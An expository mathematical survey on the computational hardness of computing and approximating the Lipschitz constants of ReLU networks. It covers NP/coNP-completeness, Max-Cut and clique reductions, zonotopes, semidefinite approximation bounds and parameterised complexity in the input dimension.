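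### Steep slopes have short proofs

We can convince someone that a network's Lipschitz constant is at least $T$ by giving them one input and its activation pattern. They run the network on that input and check that no preactivation is zero, so the pattern holds throughout a neighborhood of the input. They then multiply the matrices for that pattern and check that the norm of the product is at least $T$.

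In the three-clause example, clipping turns the input $(1.5,\,-0.5,\,0.95,\,-0.5)$ into $(1,0,0.95,0)$, which gives $F=2.75$ and leaves the switch on. The first, second and fourth coordinates of the input lie outside the interval from 0 to 1, so small changes to them do not change the output. The slope vector at this input is $(0,0,5\alpha,0)$, which proves that the Lipschitz constant is at least $5\alpha$.

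A single input where the network's slope exceeds $T$ disproves the claim that the constant is at most $T$, but checking a million inputs without finding one doesn't prove it. For the switch network, proving that the constant is 0 also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Some unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs, such as the one with eight clauses where every assignment violates exactly one, but no known method gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

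The class coNP contains the yes/no problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Deciding whether the constant is at least $T$ is in NP, and deciding whether it is at most $T$ is in coNP, because a slope steeper than $T$ certifies a "no" answer. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for their networks, the first problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard, and the second is coNP-complete. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the constant is at least $T$ is NP-complete even for convex two-layer networks.

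If every true statement of the form "the constant is at most $T$" had a short proof, a coNP-complete problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, then both NP and coNP equal P.

Unless NP equals coNP, some networks also have no short proof of any upper bound within a factor $K$ of their true constant. To see why, suppose every network had such a proof. Take the network $G$, which includes the extra input $t$, and choose $\alpha$ larger than $K$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the true constant is 1, so there would be a short proof that it is at most $K$. This would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, since a satisfiable one gives a constant of at least $\alpha\lambda$, which is larger than $K$. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability,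 and NP would equal coNP. The product bound always has a short proof, since anyone can recompute it from the weights, but it isn't within a fixed factor of the true constant.

This matters for robustness certificates because they need an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. An attacker who finds a steep region can demonstrate it immediately, but a developer who rules out steep regions by exhaustive search may still have no proof that others can check quickly. With a margin of 2, the network $G$ has a certified radius of 2 if the formula is unsatisfiable. If it is satisfiable, the Lipschitz constant supports a radius of at most $2/(\alpha\lambda)$. To justify the larger radius using the Lipschitz constant, the developer would have to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

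## Hard even when every pattern is reachable

In the hard networks of the last section, a steep piece exists only if a formula has a solution or a cut has positive weight. Now suppose that every activation pattern is reachable. The Lipschitz constant then equals the all-patterns bound, and we only have to find the pattern with the steepest slope. This is still NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

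### The reduction from quadratic maximisation

Scaman and Virmaux start from a problem about a quadratic function. Given $n$ linearly independent vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$, we have to maximise

$$Q(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^n (h_i^\top\sigma)^2=\sigma^\top H\sigma,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^n h_ih_i^\top,$$

over all vectors $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1. The matrix $H$ is positive definite, meaning that $Q(\sigma)>0$ unless $\sigma=0$, because no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all the $h_i$.

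The function $Q$ is convex, so its graph is shaped like a bowl. Minimising a convex function over a cube is easy, since walking downhill leads to the lowest point. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where every entry is 0 or 1. Finding it is harder, because there are $2^n$ corners and walking uphill can end at one that isn't the highest.

To turn this into a network, let $W_1$ be the square matrix with columns $h_1,\dots,h_n$, let $W_2$ be a row of $n$ ones, and use no biases. If $a_r$ is the $r$-th row of $W_1$, the network adds up its hidden units:

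$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^n\max(0,a_r^\top x).$$

For a pattern $\sigma$ with diagonal matrix $D$, the slope vector is

$$J_\sigma=W_2DW_1=\sigma^\top W_1=(h_1^\top\sigma,\ \dots,\ h_n^\top\sigma),$$

and its squared Euclidean length is exactly $Q(\sigma)$.

The columns of $W_1$ are linearly independent, so $W_1$ is invertible and every pattern is reachable, as with any surjective first matrix. Therefore $L(f)^2$ is the maximum of $Q$, and an algorithm that computed $L(f)$ would also solve the quadratic problem.

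In the printed proof, Scaman and Virmaux mistakenly give the norm of the slope vector as $\sum_i(h_i^\top\sigma)^2$, which is the square of the norm. Their next formula squares the norm correctly, so this slip doesn't affect the theorem.

### Where the hardness comes from

Scaman and Virmaux cite a handbook for the NP-hardness of the quadratic problem. We can derive this hardness from Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) describes the search for the steepest Euclidean slope as a generalisation of Max-Cut.

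Given a graph with $n\ge2$ vertices, the network has one hidden unit per vertex, one input per edge and one extra input per vertex. For an edge between $u$ and $v$, the edge's input has weight 1 in unit $u$ and $-1$ in unit $v$. Each vertex's input has weight $1/n$ in that vertex's unit. The output is again the sum of the hidden units.

Now turn on the units of some set $S$ of vertices. If both ends of an edge are in $S$, their weights cancel. If only one end is in $S$, the slope in that edge's input is 1 or $-1$. The squared length of the slope vector is therefore

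$$(\text{number of edges that leave } S)+\frac{|S|}{n^2}.$$

The second term is at most $1/n$, so rounding $L(f)^2$ down to a whole number gives the size of the largest cut. The extra inputs make the rows of $W_1$ linearly independent, so $W_1$ is still surjective even though it is no longer square, and every pattern remains reachable.

In a triangle, the largest cut has two edges. One active unit gives a squared slope of $2+\tfrac19$, two give $2+\tfrac29$, and all three give only $\tfrac13$, because all the edge weights cancel. So $L(f)^2=\tfrac{20}{9}$, which rounds down to 2.

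All $2^n$ slopes occur in this network, and we can compute any one of them by adding a few vectors. The only difficulty is finding the largest. Since the constant equals the all-patterns bound here, computing that bound exactly is also NP-hard, even though the bound ignores reachability.

### Three vectors in the plane

A small example shows why the obvious search can fail. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^3\max(0,a_r^\top x),\qquad a_1=(3,0),\quad a_2=(-2,2),\quad a_3=(-2,-1).$$

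Each pattern selects some of the three vectors, and its slope vector is their sum.

| Vectors selected | Sum | Length | An input with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(0,0)$ | 0 | only $(0,0)$ |
| $a_1$ | $(3,0)$ | 3 | $(3,0)$ |
| $a_2$ | $(-2,2)$ | 2.83 | $(-1,3)$ |
| $a_3$ | $(-2,-1)$ | 2.24 | $(-1,-2)$ |
| $a_1,a_2$ | $(1,2)$ | 2.24 | $(1,2)$ |
| $a_1,a_3$ | $(1,-1)$ | 1.41 | $(1,-3)$ |
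| $a_2,a_3$ | $(-4,1)$ | 4.12 | $(-4,1)$ |
| all three | $(-1,1)$ | 1.41 | none |

A greedy search starts with the longest vector, $a_1$, and adds another whenever that makes the sum longer. Adding $a_2$ shortens the sum to 2.24 and adding $a_3$ shortens it to 1.41, so the search stops at 3. Replacing $a_1$ with $a_2$ or $a_3$ also gives a shorter length. The best choice is $a_2$ and $a_3$ together, which gives a slope of $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12. At the input $(-4,1)$, the preactivations are $-12$, 10 and 7, so exactly those two units are on.

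The product bound is about 7.2, because $W_1$ has norm 4.16 and $W_2=(1,1,1)$ has norm $\sqrt3$.

Greedy search can do much worse than this. With one vector $(1.1,0)$ and a hundred copies of $(-1,0)$, it stops at a length of 1.1, while the hundred copies sum to a vector of length 100.

### The steepest pattern is always reachable

The example has only two inputs, and not every pattern is reachable. Since $2a_1+a_2+2a_3=0$, the three preactivations can't all be positive, and the pattern with every unit off holds only at the origin. Neither pattern affects the constant, and unreachable patterns never do in a two-layer network whose output weights are all positive.

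We can assume that the output weights are 1, by multiplying each $a_r$ by its unit's output weight. Let $s$ be the longest sum of any selection of nonzero vectors $a_r$, and use $s$ itself as the input. If $a_r$ is in the selection, removing it can't make the sum longer, so

$$\|s-a_r\|^2=\|s\|^2-2a_r^\top s+\|a_r\|^2\le\|s\|^2,$$

which means that $a_r^\top s\ge\tfrac12\|a_r\|^2>0$. Unit $r$ is therefore on at $s$. If $a_r$ is not in the selection, adding it can't make the sum longer, and the same calculation gives $a_r^\top s\le-\tfrac12\|a_r\|^2<0$, so unit $r$ is off. The input $s$ produces exactly the pattern that selects $s$, and no preactivation is zero there.

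Biases can't prevent this, because at the input $ts$ the preactivation $t\,a_r^\top s+b_r$ has the same sign as $a_r^\top s$ once $t$ is large enough. The global constant therefore doesn't depend on the biases, unlike in networks with mixed output signs.

The argument fails for negative output weights. If unit $r$ has output weight $-1$, it contributes $-a_r$ to the slope. The longest sum $s$ includes this contribution when $-a_r^\top s$ is positive, but then $a_r^\top s$ is negative, so the unit is off at the input $s$. This is why the steepest pattern was unreachable in the earlier example $\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x)$. If the second output weight is changed from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, the slopes on the two reachable regions are 1 and $-\tfrac12$. The unreachable pattern with both units on then has slope $\tfrac12$, which no longer exceeds the true constant of 1.

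There is also a geometric explanation. We can write $\max(0,a_r^\top x)$ as the largest value of $\lambda_r a_r^\top x$ for $\lambda_r$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the units gives

$$f(x)=\max_{z\in Z}z^\top x,\qquad Z=\Bigl\{\sum_r\lambda_ra_r:\ 0\le\lambda_r\le1\Bigr\}.$$

The set $Z$ is a zonotope, and $f$ is its support function, so for a vector $x$ of length 1, $f(x)$ measures how far $Z$ extends in the direction $x$. In the example, $Z$ is a hexagon whose corners are the six sums with reachable patterns. The other two sums, $(0,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, lie inside it.

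Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use this formula to prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length $R$ of the longest vector in $Z$. If $z$ attains the maximum for $x$, then $f(x)-f(y)\le z^\top(x-y)\le R\|x-y\|$, so the constant is at most $R$. It is also at least $R$, because if $z$ is a longest vector in $Z$, the network returns 0 at the origin and at least $z^\top z=R^2$ at the input $z$, which is a distance $R$ away. In the example, $f(-4,1)=10+7=17$ at a distance of $\sqrt{17}$ from the origin.

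Das and colleagues explain that the corners of $Z$ correspond one to one to the regions on which the network without biases is affine, and that each corner is the slope vector of its region. Every norm is convex, so its maximum over $Z$ occurs at a corner. A steepest pattern is therefore reachable whichever norm we use on the input.

The networks in the two reductions above have only positive output weights, so their steepest pattern would be reachable even without an invertible or surjective first matrix. The yes/no version of finding that pattern is still NP-complete. These networks are convex and trivial to minimise, since their output is never negative and is 0 at the origin. Computing the Lipschitz constant instead requires maximising a convex function, the norm, over the zonotope. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's reduction keeps the number of inputs small, which matters in the next section.

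The problem of maximising norms over zonotopes is older than its use for neural networks. Das and colleagues credit Hans Bodlaender and colleagues with proving in 1990 that it is NP-hard. The problem is also known as Longest Vector Sum and has applications in clustering and signal processing.

### An approximation within 26%

With the $L_1$ norm on the input, we want the sum with the largest single entry in absolute value. For each coordinate, we add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately, then keep the largest total in absolute value across all coordinates. In the example, the first coordinate gives 3 and $-4$ and the second gives 2 and $-1$, so the $L_1$ constant is 4. Froese and colleagues extend this to convex networks of any depth by solving two linear programs per input.

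This also gives a rough estimate of the Euclidean constant. The Euclidean length of a vector with $d$ entries is between 1 and $\sqrt d$ times its largest absolute entry, so the example's Euclidean constant lies between 4 and 5.66. With 784 inputs, the upper bound is 28 times the lower bound.

A much better method replaces the 0s and 1s with vectors. First write $\sigma_r=(1+t_r)/2$, where $t_r$ is 1 or $-1$, and let $a_0$ be the sum of all the $a_r$. The selected sum becomes $\tfrac12(a_0+\sum_r t_ra_r)$. We can give $a_0$ a sign $t_0$ as well, because flipping every sign at once does not change the length. This gives

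$$4L^2=\max_{t_0,\dots,t_n=\pm1}\ \sum_{i,j=0}^n(a_i^\top a_j)\,t_it_j .$$

We replace each sign $t_i$ with a unit vector $v_i$ in $n+1$ dimensions, and each product $t_it_j$ with $v_i^\top v_j$. The signs are a special case, so the maximum cannot fall. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program in which the unknown is a matrix. Here the matrix contains all the products $v_i^\top v_j$. Algorithms solve such programs to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Half the square root of the new maximum is an upper bound $U$ on $L$.

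To see how far $U$ can exceed $L$, we turn the vectors back into signs. Choose a random direction and set $t_i$ to 1 if $v_i$ lies on the positive side and to $-1$ otherwise. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get different signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the average of $t_it_j$ is

$$1-\frac{2\theta}{\pi}=\frac2\pi\arcsin(v_i^\top v_j).$$

Replacing each $\arcsin(v_i^\top v_j)$ with $v_i^\top v_j$ does not raise the weighted sum. The power series of $\arcsin y-y$ has no negative coefficients, so the differences form a positive semidefinite matrix (one whose quadratic form is never negative). The numbers $a_i^\top a_j$ form another, and multiplying two such matrices entry by entry and adding up the results never gives a negative total. The random signs therefore achieve at least $2/\pi$ of the relaxed maximum on average, and some choice of signs does at least as well as the average.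 Taking square roots gives

$$L\le U\le\sqrt{\pi/2}\;L\approx1.2533\,L .$$

Yurii Nesterov proved this guarantee for quadratic forms in 1998, and Wang and colleagues apply it to two-layer networks. For the triangle without the extra vertex inputs, the best $v_i$ point 120 degrees apart and give $U=1.5$, while the true constant is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

In the three-vector example, $U$ is exactly $\sqrt{17}$, and there is a short proof that no selection is longer. Assign the weights $y_0,\dots,y_3=10,24,20,14$ to $a_0,\dots,a_3$. A calculation with a 2-by-2 matrix shows that $\sum_i(a_i^\top u)^2/y_i\le1$ for every vector $u$ of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

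$$\Bigl(\sum_i t_i\,a_i^\top u\Bigr)^2\le\Bigl(\sum_iy_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i\frac{(a_i^\top u)^2}{y_i}\Bigr)\le68 .$$

So no signed sum is longer than $\sqrt{68}$, and no selected sum is longer than half that, $\sqrt{17}$. Suitable weights exist for every two-layer network with positive output weights, and these prove an upper bound within about 26% of the true constant. For any fixed factor, some of the switch networks in the last section have no such short proof of an upper bound within that factor of the true constant, unless NP equals coNP.

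### The limits of approximation

If P ≠ NP, the Max-Cut reduction already rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the slope. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the largest cut is NP-hard. The squared slope matches the size of the cut almost exactly, so approximating the slope to within 3% is also NP-hard.

The exact limit is the factor that Nesterov's method achieves. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, prove that achieving any better constant factor is NP-hard for the version with signs, which asks for the longest vector of the form $\sum_r\pm a_r$. According to *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025), an earlier proof by Subhash Khot and Assaf Naor relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption about how hard certain constraint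 problems are to approximate.

The version with signs is also a Lipschitz problem. The network

$$\sum_r\bigl[\max(0,a_r^\top x)+\max(0,-a_r^\top x)\bigr]$$

has two units for each vector. Its steepest pattern turns on one unit of each pair, which amounts to choosing a sign for each $a_r$. If we give each unit an additional input of its own with a tiny weight, every pattern becomes reachable and the constant barely changes. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is therefore the best possible in polynomial time even when every pattern is reachable, unless P = NP.

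Other input norms have different limits. For the $L_\infty$ norm, Wang and colleagues obtain a guarantee from Grothendieck's constant $K_G$, whose exact value is unknown but lies between about 1.676 and 1.783.

| Input norm | Polynomial-time guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | exact | none |
| $L_p$ with $1<p<2$ | no constant factor | hard within almost polynomial factors |
| $L_2$ | factor 1.2533 | NP-hard to improve |
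| $L_\infty$ | factor $K_G<1.783$ | no better than $K_G$ under the Unique Games Conjecture |

Some norms therefore allow no constant-factor approximation, even when every pattern is reachable. Under the Euclidean norm, approximation loses at most a factor of 1.2533 when the only difficulty is choosing among reachable patterns, but the reachability switch rules out approximation within any factor for networks with three or more layers.

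The semidefinite program also approximates the all-patterns bound for two-layer networks with negative output weights, if we first multiply each $a_r$ by its output weight. But with negative weights, that bound may be far from the true constant. For the earlier network with 100 units, alternating output signs and every bias equal to 1, the program returns 50, although the function is zero everywhere.

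Wang and colleagues found no such gap in a network with 16 hidden units trained on MNIST. They measured the slope of one output under the $L_\infty$ input norm. The largest slope over all 65,536 activation patterns was 175.24. The largest slope at 200,000 random inputs was the same, so a steepest pattern was evidently reachable. The semidefinite program gave 185.18, about 6% too high, while the product bound was 578.54. With 256 units, they could no longer try every pattern. Sampling gave a lower bound of 306.98 and the semidefinite program gave an upper bound of 425.04, so the true constant lies between the two.

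## How the difficulty depends on dimension, depth and accuracy

Most of the hard networks described so far have at least one input for every variable of a formula or every vertex of a graph. Many networks in use have fewer inputs, such as a controller that reads only a handful of sensor values. Image networks have many inputs, but researchers often assume that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Does the Lipschitz constant become easy to compute when a network has few inputs?

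### Listing every region

When the input dimension is small, there are few enough reachable patterns to list them all. Froese and colleagues do this one hidden layer at a time. For each region, their procedure stores the inequalities that define it and the affine map the network computes there. It then cuts the region along the zero sets of the next layer's units and keeps the pieces that have an interior. After the last hidden layer, it takes the largest slope over all regions.

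For a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ units per hidden layer and a total size of $N$ bits, this takes time

$$n^{(\ell-1)d}\cdot\text{poly}(N).$$

This is polynomial for fixed $d$ and $\ell$, but the exponent is their product, to within one layer. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units has at most about 500,000 regions with two inputs and $2.7\times10^{23}$ with ten. Adding a second hidden layer of the same width doubles the exponent.

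A running time like $2^d n^3$, where the dimension affects only the factor in front, would be much better than $n^d$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, the first is about $10^{12}$ steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The second is $10^{30}$ steps, or about 30 trillion years. An algorithm of the first kind would make the problem fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in $d$, just as reachability is FPT in the number of ReLU units. Some questions about networks are FPT in $d$. For example, we can decide in time $(d+1)^d\cdot\text{poly}(N)$ whether a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

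### Cliques and the W-hierarchy

The standard evidence against an FPT algorithm comes from cliques. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. To check whether a graph with $n$ vertices has a clique of size $k$, we can try every set of $k$ vertices, which takes about $n^k$ steps. The exponent grows with $k$, just as it grows with $d$ when we list regions, and no known algorithm avoids this growth. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time $g(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ for any function $g$, which rules out even an exponent of $\sqrt k$.

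To transfer this hardness to networks, we need a parameterised reduction, in which the number of inputs depends only on $k$, not on the size of the graph. The earlier reduction from 3SAT doesn't qualify, because it uses one input per variable. An algorithm that takes time $2^d$ on the resulting networks would solve the formulas in time $2^n$, which is no better than trying every assignment.

The clique problem belongs to a class called W[1], the first level of the W-hierarchy:

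$$\text{FPT}\subseteq \text{W}[1]\subseteq \text{W}[2]\subseteq\cdots$$

Most researchers believe that every level is strictly larger than the one before. The levels come from the problem of deciding whether a bounded-depth circuit of logic gates can output true when exactly $k$ of its inputs are true. The level is the largest number of gates with at least three incoming wires on any path through the circuit.

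Checking for a clique takes one big gate, an AND that confirms that no two chosen vertices lack an edge. Choosing $k$ vertices so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour is in W[2], because checking the choice takes two layers of big gates. The first has an OR for each vertex, over itself and its neighbours, and the second is an AND that combines the results.

A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] has a parameterised reduction to it. Such a problem has no FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1], which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

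### A clique in a network with few inputs

Froese and colleagues build a two-layer network from a version of the clique problem in which each vertex has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value indicates which vertex of that colour we choose.

Each vertex first gets a whole number $\omega$, selected so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. For three colours with two vertices each, we can use 1 and 2 for red, 4 and 8 for green, and 13 and 21 for blue. The network then has a narrow spike for each vertex, made from three ReLU units:

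$$\max(0,\,8(x-\omega)+1)-2\max(0,\,8(x-\omega))+\max(0,\,8(x-\omega)-1).$$

This function is 1 at $x=\omega$ and falls to 0 at a distance of $\tfrac18$ on either side. Each edge has a similar spike, half as steep and twice as wide, which depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, an edge between vertices 1 and 4 produces a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 5.

The output is the sum of all the spikes. If vertices 1, 4 and 13 form a clique, the input $(1,4,13)$ is at the top of three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. If the edge between 4 and 13 is missing, there is no spike at 17, because no other pair adds up to 17. The output at this input is then 5. In general, the maximum output is $T=k+\tfrac12k(k-1)$ if the graph has a clique with all $k$ colours, and at most $T-1$ otherwise.

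To turn this difference in height into a difference in slope, we add an input $y$ that shifts all the others at once:

$$h(x,y)=f(x_1+Ty,\ \dots,\ x_k+Ty).$$

On its rising side, a vertex spike has slope $8T$ in $y$. An edge spike is half as steep but depends on two shifted inputs, so its slope is also $8T$. If a clique exists, some region lies on the rising side of $T$ spikes at once, which gives a slope of $8T^2$. If not, at most $T-1$ spikes can overlap. Each contributes a slope vector of norm at most $8(T+1)$, which allows for the other inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

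$$8(T-1)(T+1)=8T^2-8.$$

For three colours, the constant is at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one.

The network has only $k+1$ inputs, so for every $L_p$ norm, computing the constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. The difficulty again comes from reachability. If every pair of colours has at least one edge, the all-patterns bound is at least $8T^2$ whether or not there is a clique, because it can combine the rising sides of spikes that never overlap. Requiring small or sparse weights doesn't remove the hardness, since each hidden unit has at most three nonzero incoming weights, and their size is polynomial in the size of the graph.

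The Exponential Time Hypothesis also rules out any running time of the form $g(d)\,N^{o(d)}$, so listing the regions is close to the best possible. The constant in the exponent may still be improvable, as Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could run in time $n^{cd}$ for some $c<1$.

### Additional layers

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant of an $\ell$-layer network exactly is W[$\ell-1$]-hard in the number of inputs, so the problem moves up the W-hierarchy as depth increases. The result is in the September 2026 revision of their preprint, which extends the ICLR 2026 conference version.

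The networks in the proof simulate circuits. Each of the $k$ inputs holds the number of one variable to set to true, and spikes in the first hidden layer detect these numbers. The later layers evaluate the gates. If $S$ is the sum of $m$ incoming values between 0 and 1, two units are enough for each gate:

$$\text{OR}:\ \max(0,S)-\max(0,S-1),\qquad \text{AND}:\ \max(0,S-m+1)-\max(0,S-m).$$

Each further layer therefore adds one level of big gates, so each network depth corresponds to a level of the hierarchy.

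Approximation within any factor is also hard with few inputs, as long as the network has at least three layers. The proof uses the final ReLU switch from the earlier reductions, which takes up one layer, so the theorem gives W[$\ell-2$]-hardness for $\ell$ layers. (The abstract says W[$\ell-1$], one level higher than the theorem in the text.)

### The open question about convex networks

The spikes need output weights of both signs. If every output weight is positive, the network's function is convex, so it can't rise to a peak and come back down, and we can't use spikes to mark individual vertices. The steepest pattern of a two-layer convex network is also always reachable. These two facts give some reason to hope for an FPT algorithm.

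Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Skutella posed this as an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). Vladimir Shenmaier had asked an equivalent question in 2020 about finding the longest sum of a set of vectors. The best exact algorithms for the Euclidean norm list the corners of the zonotope, which takes time $n^{d-1}\cdot\text{poly}(N)$.

Several independent preprints gave a negative answer in August 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the Euclidean constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Das and colleagues prove the same for every $L_p$ norm with a rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, and report that Yang Cao, Haoran Qi and Hanzhi Wang did so too. They also cite a proof for the Euclidean case by a pipeline of AI agents. The four reductions differ considerably in their details, so an error in one would not overturn the result.

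All four proofs place points on or near a circle. This helps because a reduction must enforce an exclusive choice, such as exactly one vertex from a list, whereas a zonotope consists of sums in which each vector is included or left out independently of the others. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana enforce the exclusive choice with a gadget they call a lifted selector.

Suppose there are three candidates, represented by the points

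$$c_1=(0,1),\qquad c_2=(-0.6,\,0.8),\qquad c_3=(-0.8,\,0.6).$$

These points and their negatives are the corners of a hexagon inside the unit circle. The selector's vectors are three of the hexagon's sides, $g_1=c_2-c_1$, $g_2=c_3-c_2$ and $g_3=-c_1-c_3$. We start at $c_1$ and add any subset of these vectors.

| Vectors added | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| none | $c_1$ | 1 |
| $g_1$ | $c_2$ | 1 |
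| $g_1,g_2$ | $c_3$ | 1 |
| $g_1,g_2,g_3$ | $-c_1$ | 1 |
| $g_2,g_3$ | $-c_2$ | 1 |
| $g_3$ | $-c_3$ | 1 |
| $g_2$ | $(-0.2,\,0.8)$ | 0.82 |
| $g_1,g_3$ | $(0.2,\,-0.8)$ | 0.82 |

Six of the eight selections reach a corner, and the other two give shorter vectors. Maximising the length therefore requires choosing one candidate, up to sign.

We can also add a label to each candidate as additional coordinates. Because $g_1$ is the difference between two candidates, adding it to $c_1$ replaces the label of $c_1$ with that of $c_2$. Every corner therefore has the correct label or, at the opposite corner, its negative.

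The labels make it possible to check that different selectors' choices are consistent. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from the problem of finding a copy of a small pattern graph inside a large one, where each of the pattern's $k$ vertices has its own list of candidates. For each vertex of the pattern, a selector picks a vertex of the large graph, and for each edge of the pattern, another selector picks an edge. The chosen edges must end at the chosen vertices. To check this, an edge selector and a vertex selector add their labels, which are unit vectors, in the same two coordinates. If the labels agree, the sum has length 2, and otherwise it is shorter. The whole vector reaches its greatest possible length only if every check succeeds. One more coordinate, with very large entries, ensures that the longest sum includes the starting point of every selector.

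In their patterns, every vertex has three neighbours, so there are $3k/2$ edges and $3k$ checks. With two coordinates for each selector and each check, the network has $11k+1$ inputs. Das and colleagues start from multicoloured clique and need only $2k$ inputs for the Euclidean norm. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this lets them rule out a running time of $g(d)\,N^{o(d)}$, which is a stronger result than the $g(d)\,N^{o(d/\log d)}$ ruled out by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana. Listing the corners is therefore essentially optimal for convex networks too.

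### The price of accuracy

For two-layer convex networks with few inputs, approximation is easier than exact computation. Given a direction $u$, we can quickly find the point of the zonotope that extends furthest in that direction by adding every $a_r$ with $a_r^\top u>0$. Suppose the longest vector in the zonotope has length $R$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with $u$. Our sum extends at least as far in the direction $u$ as this vector does, so its length is at least $R\cos\theta$. We can therefore try every direction in a spherical net, a set of directions spaced closely enough that one must be near the longest vector, and keep the longest result.

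Coming within 1% of the true constant requires $\theta$ to be at most about 8 degrees. In the plane, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough, but in ten dimensions we need more than 300 million. The largest permitted $\theta$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error, and the set of all possible directions is a sphere of dimension $d-1$, so the number of directions needed grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ for fixed $d$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana state the running time as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the network. For any fixed accuracy, the problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of inputs.

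Froese and colleagues describe a randomised alternative that replaces the $n$ vectors with order $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ vectors. With high probability, these generate a zonotope that matches the original to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. We can then list its corners, whose number does not depend on $n$.

High accuracy still requires a lot of computation. Each additional decimal digit multiplies the number of directions in the net by $10^{(d-1)/2}$, which is about 3 in the plane but more than 30,000 in ten dimensions. Ideally, the increase in running time per digit would not depend on the dimension. For example, an algorithm with running time $2^d n^3/\varepsilon$ would take ten times as long for each additional digit in any dimension.

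Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm runs in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the network's size and $1/\varepsilon$, unless FPT = W[1]. Their proof depends on how much a failed check shortens the longest vector. If the large graph has $v$ vertices, the squared length falls by at least

$$\delta=\frac{1}{3(v^2+1)^2}$$

from a maximum $M$ that is polynomial in the size of the graph. An error of $\varepsilon=\delta/(16M)$ is small enough to tell whether the graph contains the pattern, and $1/\varepsilon$ is still only polynomial in the graph's size. The hypothetical algorithm would therefore solve a W[1]-hard problem in FPT time.

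The argument would fail if a wrong choice shortened the vector by only an exponentially small amount, because $1/\varepsilon$ would then be exponentially large. Much of the proof therefore deals with the selector. If the circle is scaled to radius 1 and there are $m$ candidates, any selection that misses the corners has a squared length at least $1/(6(m^2+1)^2)$ below that of a corner.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ in the running time must grow with the dimension $d$. Das and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang rule out any dependence of the form $(1/\varepsilon)^{o(d)}$ and give a deterministic algorithm with exponent $(d-1)/2$, so the net's exponent is optimal up to a constant factor. The semidefinite program from the previous section avoids this exponential growth, but its estimate is guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.2533.

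Two-layer networks with mixed signs do not allow the kind of trade-off that a net provides. In the clique construction, the constant is either at least $8T^2$ or at most $8T^2-8$, where $T$ depends only on $k$. An error of $1/(3T^2)$ is small enough to distinguish the two cases. An approximation algorithm with running time $g(d,1/\varepsilon)\cdot\text{poly}(N)$, for any function $g$, would therefore find cliques in FPT time.

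### One input and many layers

With a single input, a two-layer network is easy, since $n$ hidden units give at most $n+1$ intervals. A deep network can have exponentially many. Take the tent map

$$g(x)=\max(0,2x)-2\max(0,2x-1),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. If we apply $g$ twice, the input crosses the whole range from 0 to 1 on the way up and again on the way down, which gives two tents. Applying it $k$ times gives $2^k$ pieces with slopes $\pm2^k$. Twenty applications take 40 ReLU units and produce about a million pieces.

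*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, a preprint from June 2026, uses these pieces to represent every assignment of truth values to a formula. For two variables $a$ and $b$, the network computes the signals

$$A(x)=g(\max(0,2g(x)-1)),\qquad B(x)=g(g(\max(0,2x-1))).$$

On each quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, each signal is either zero or a tent of height 1 with slopes $\pm8$. We read a tent as true and zero as false. The four quarters then cover all four assignments.

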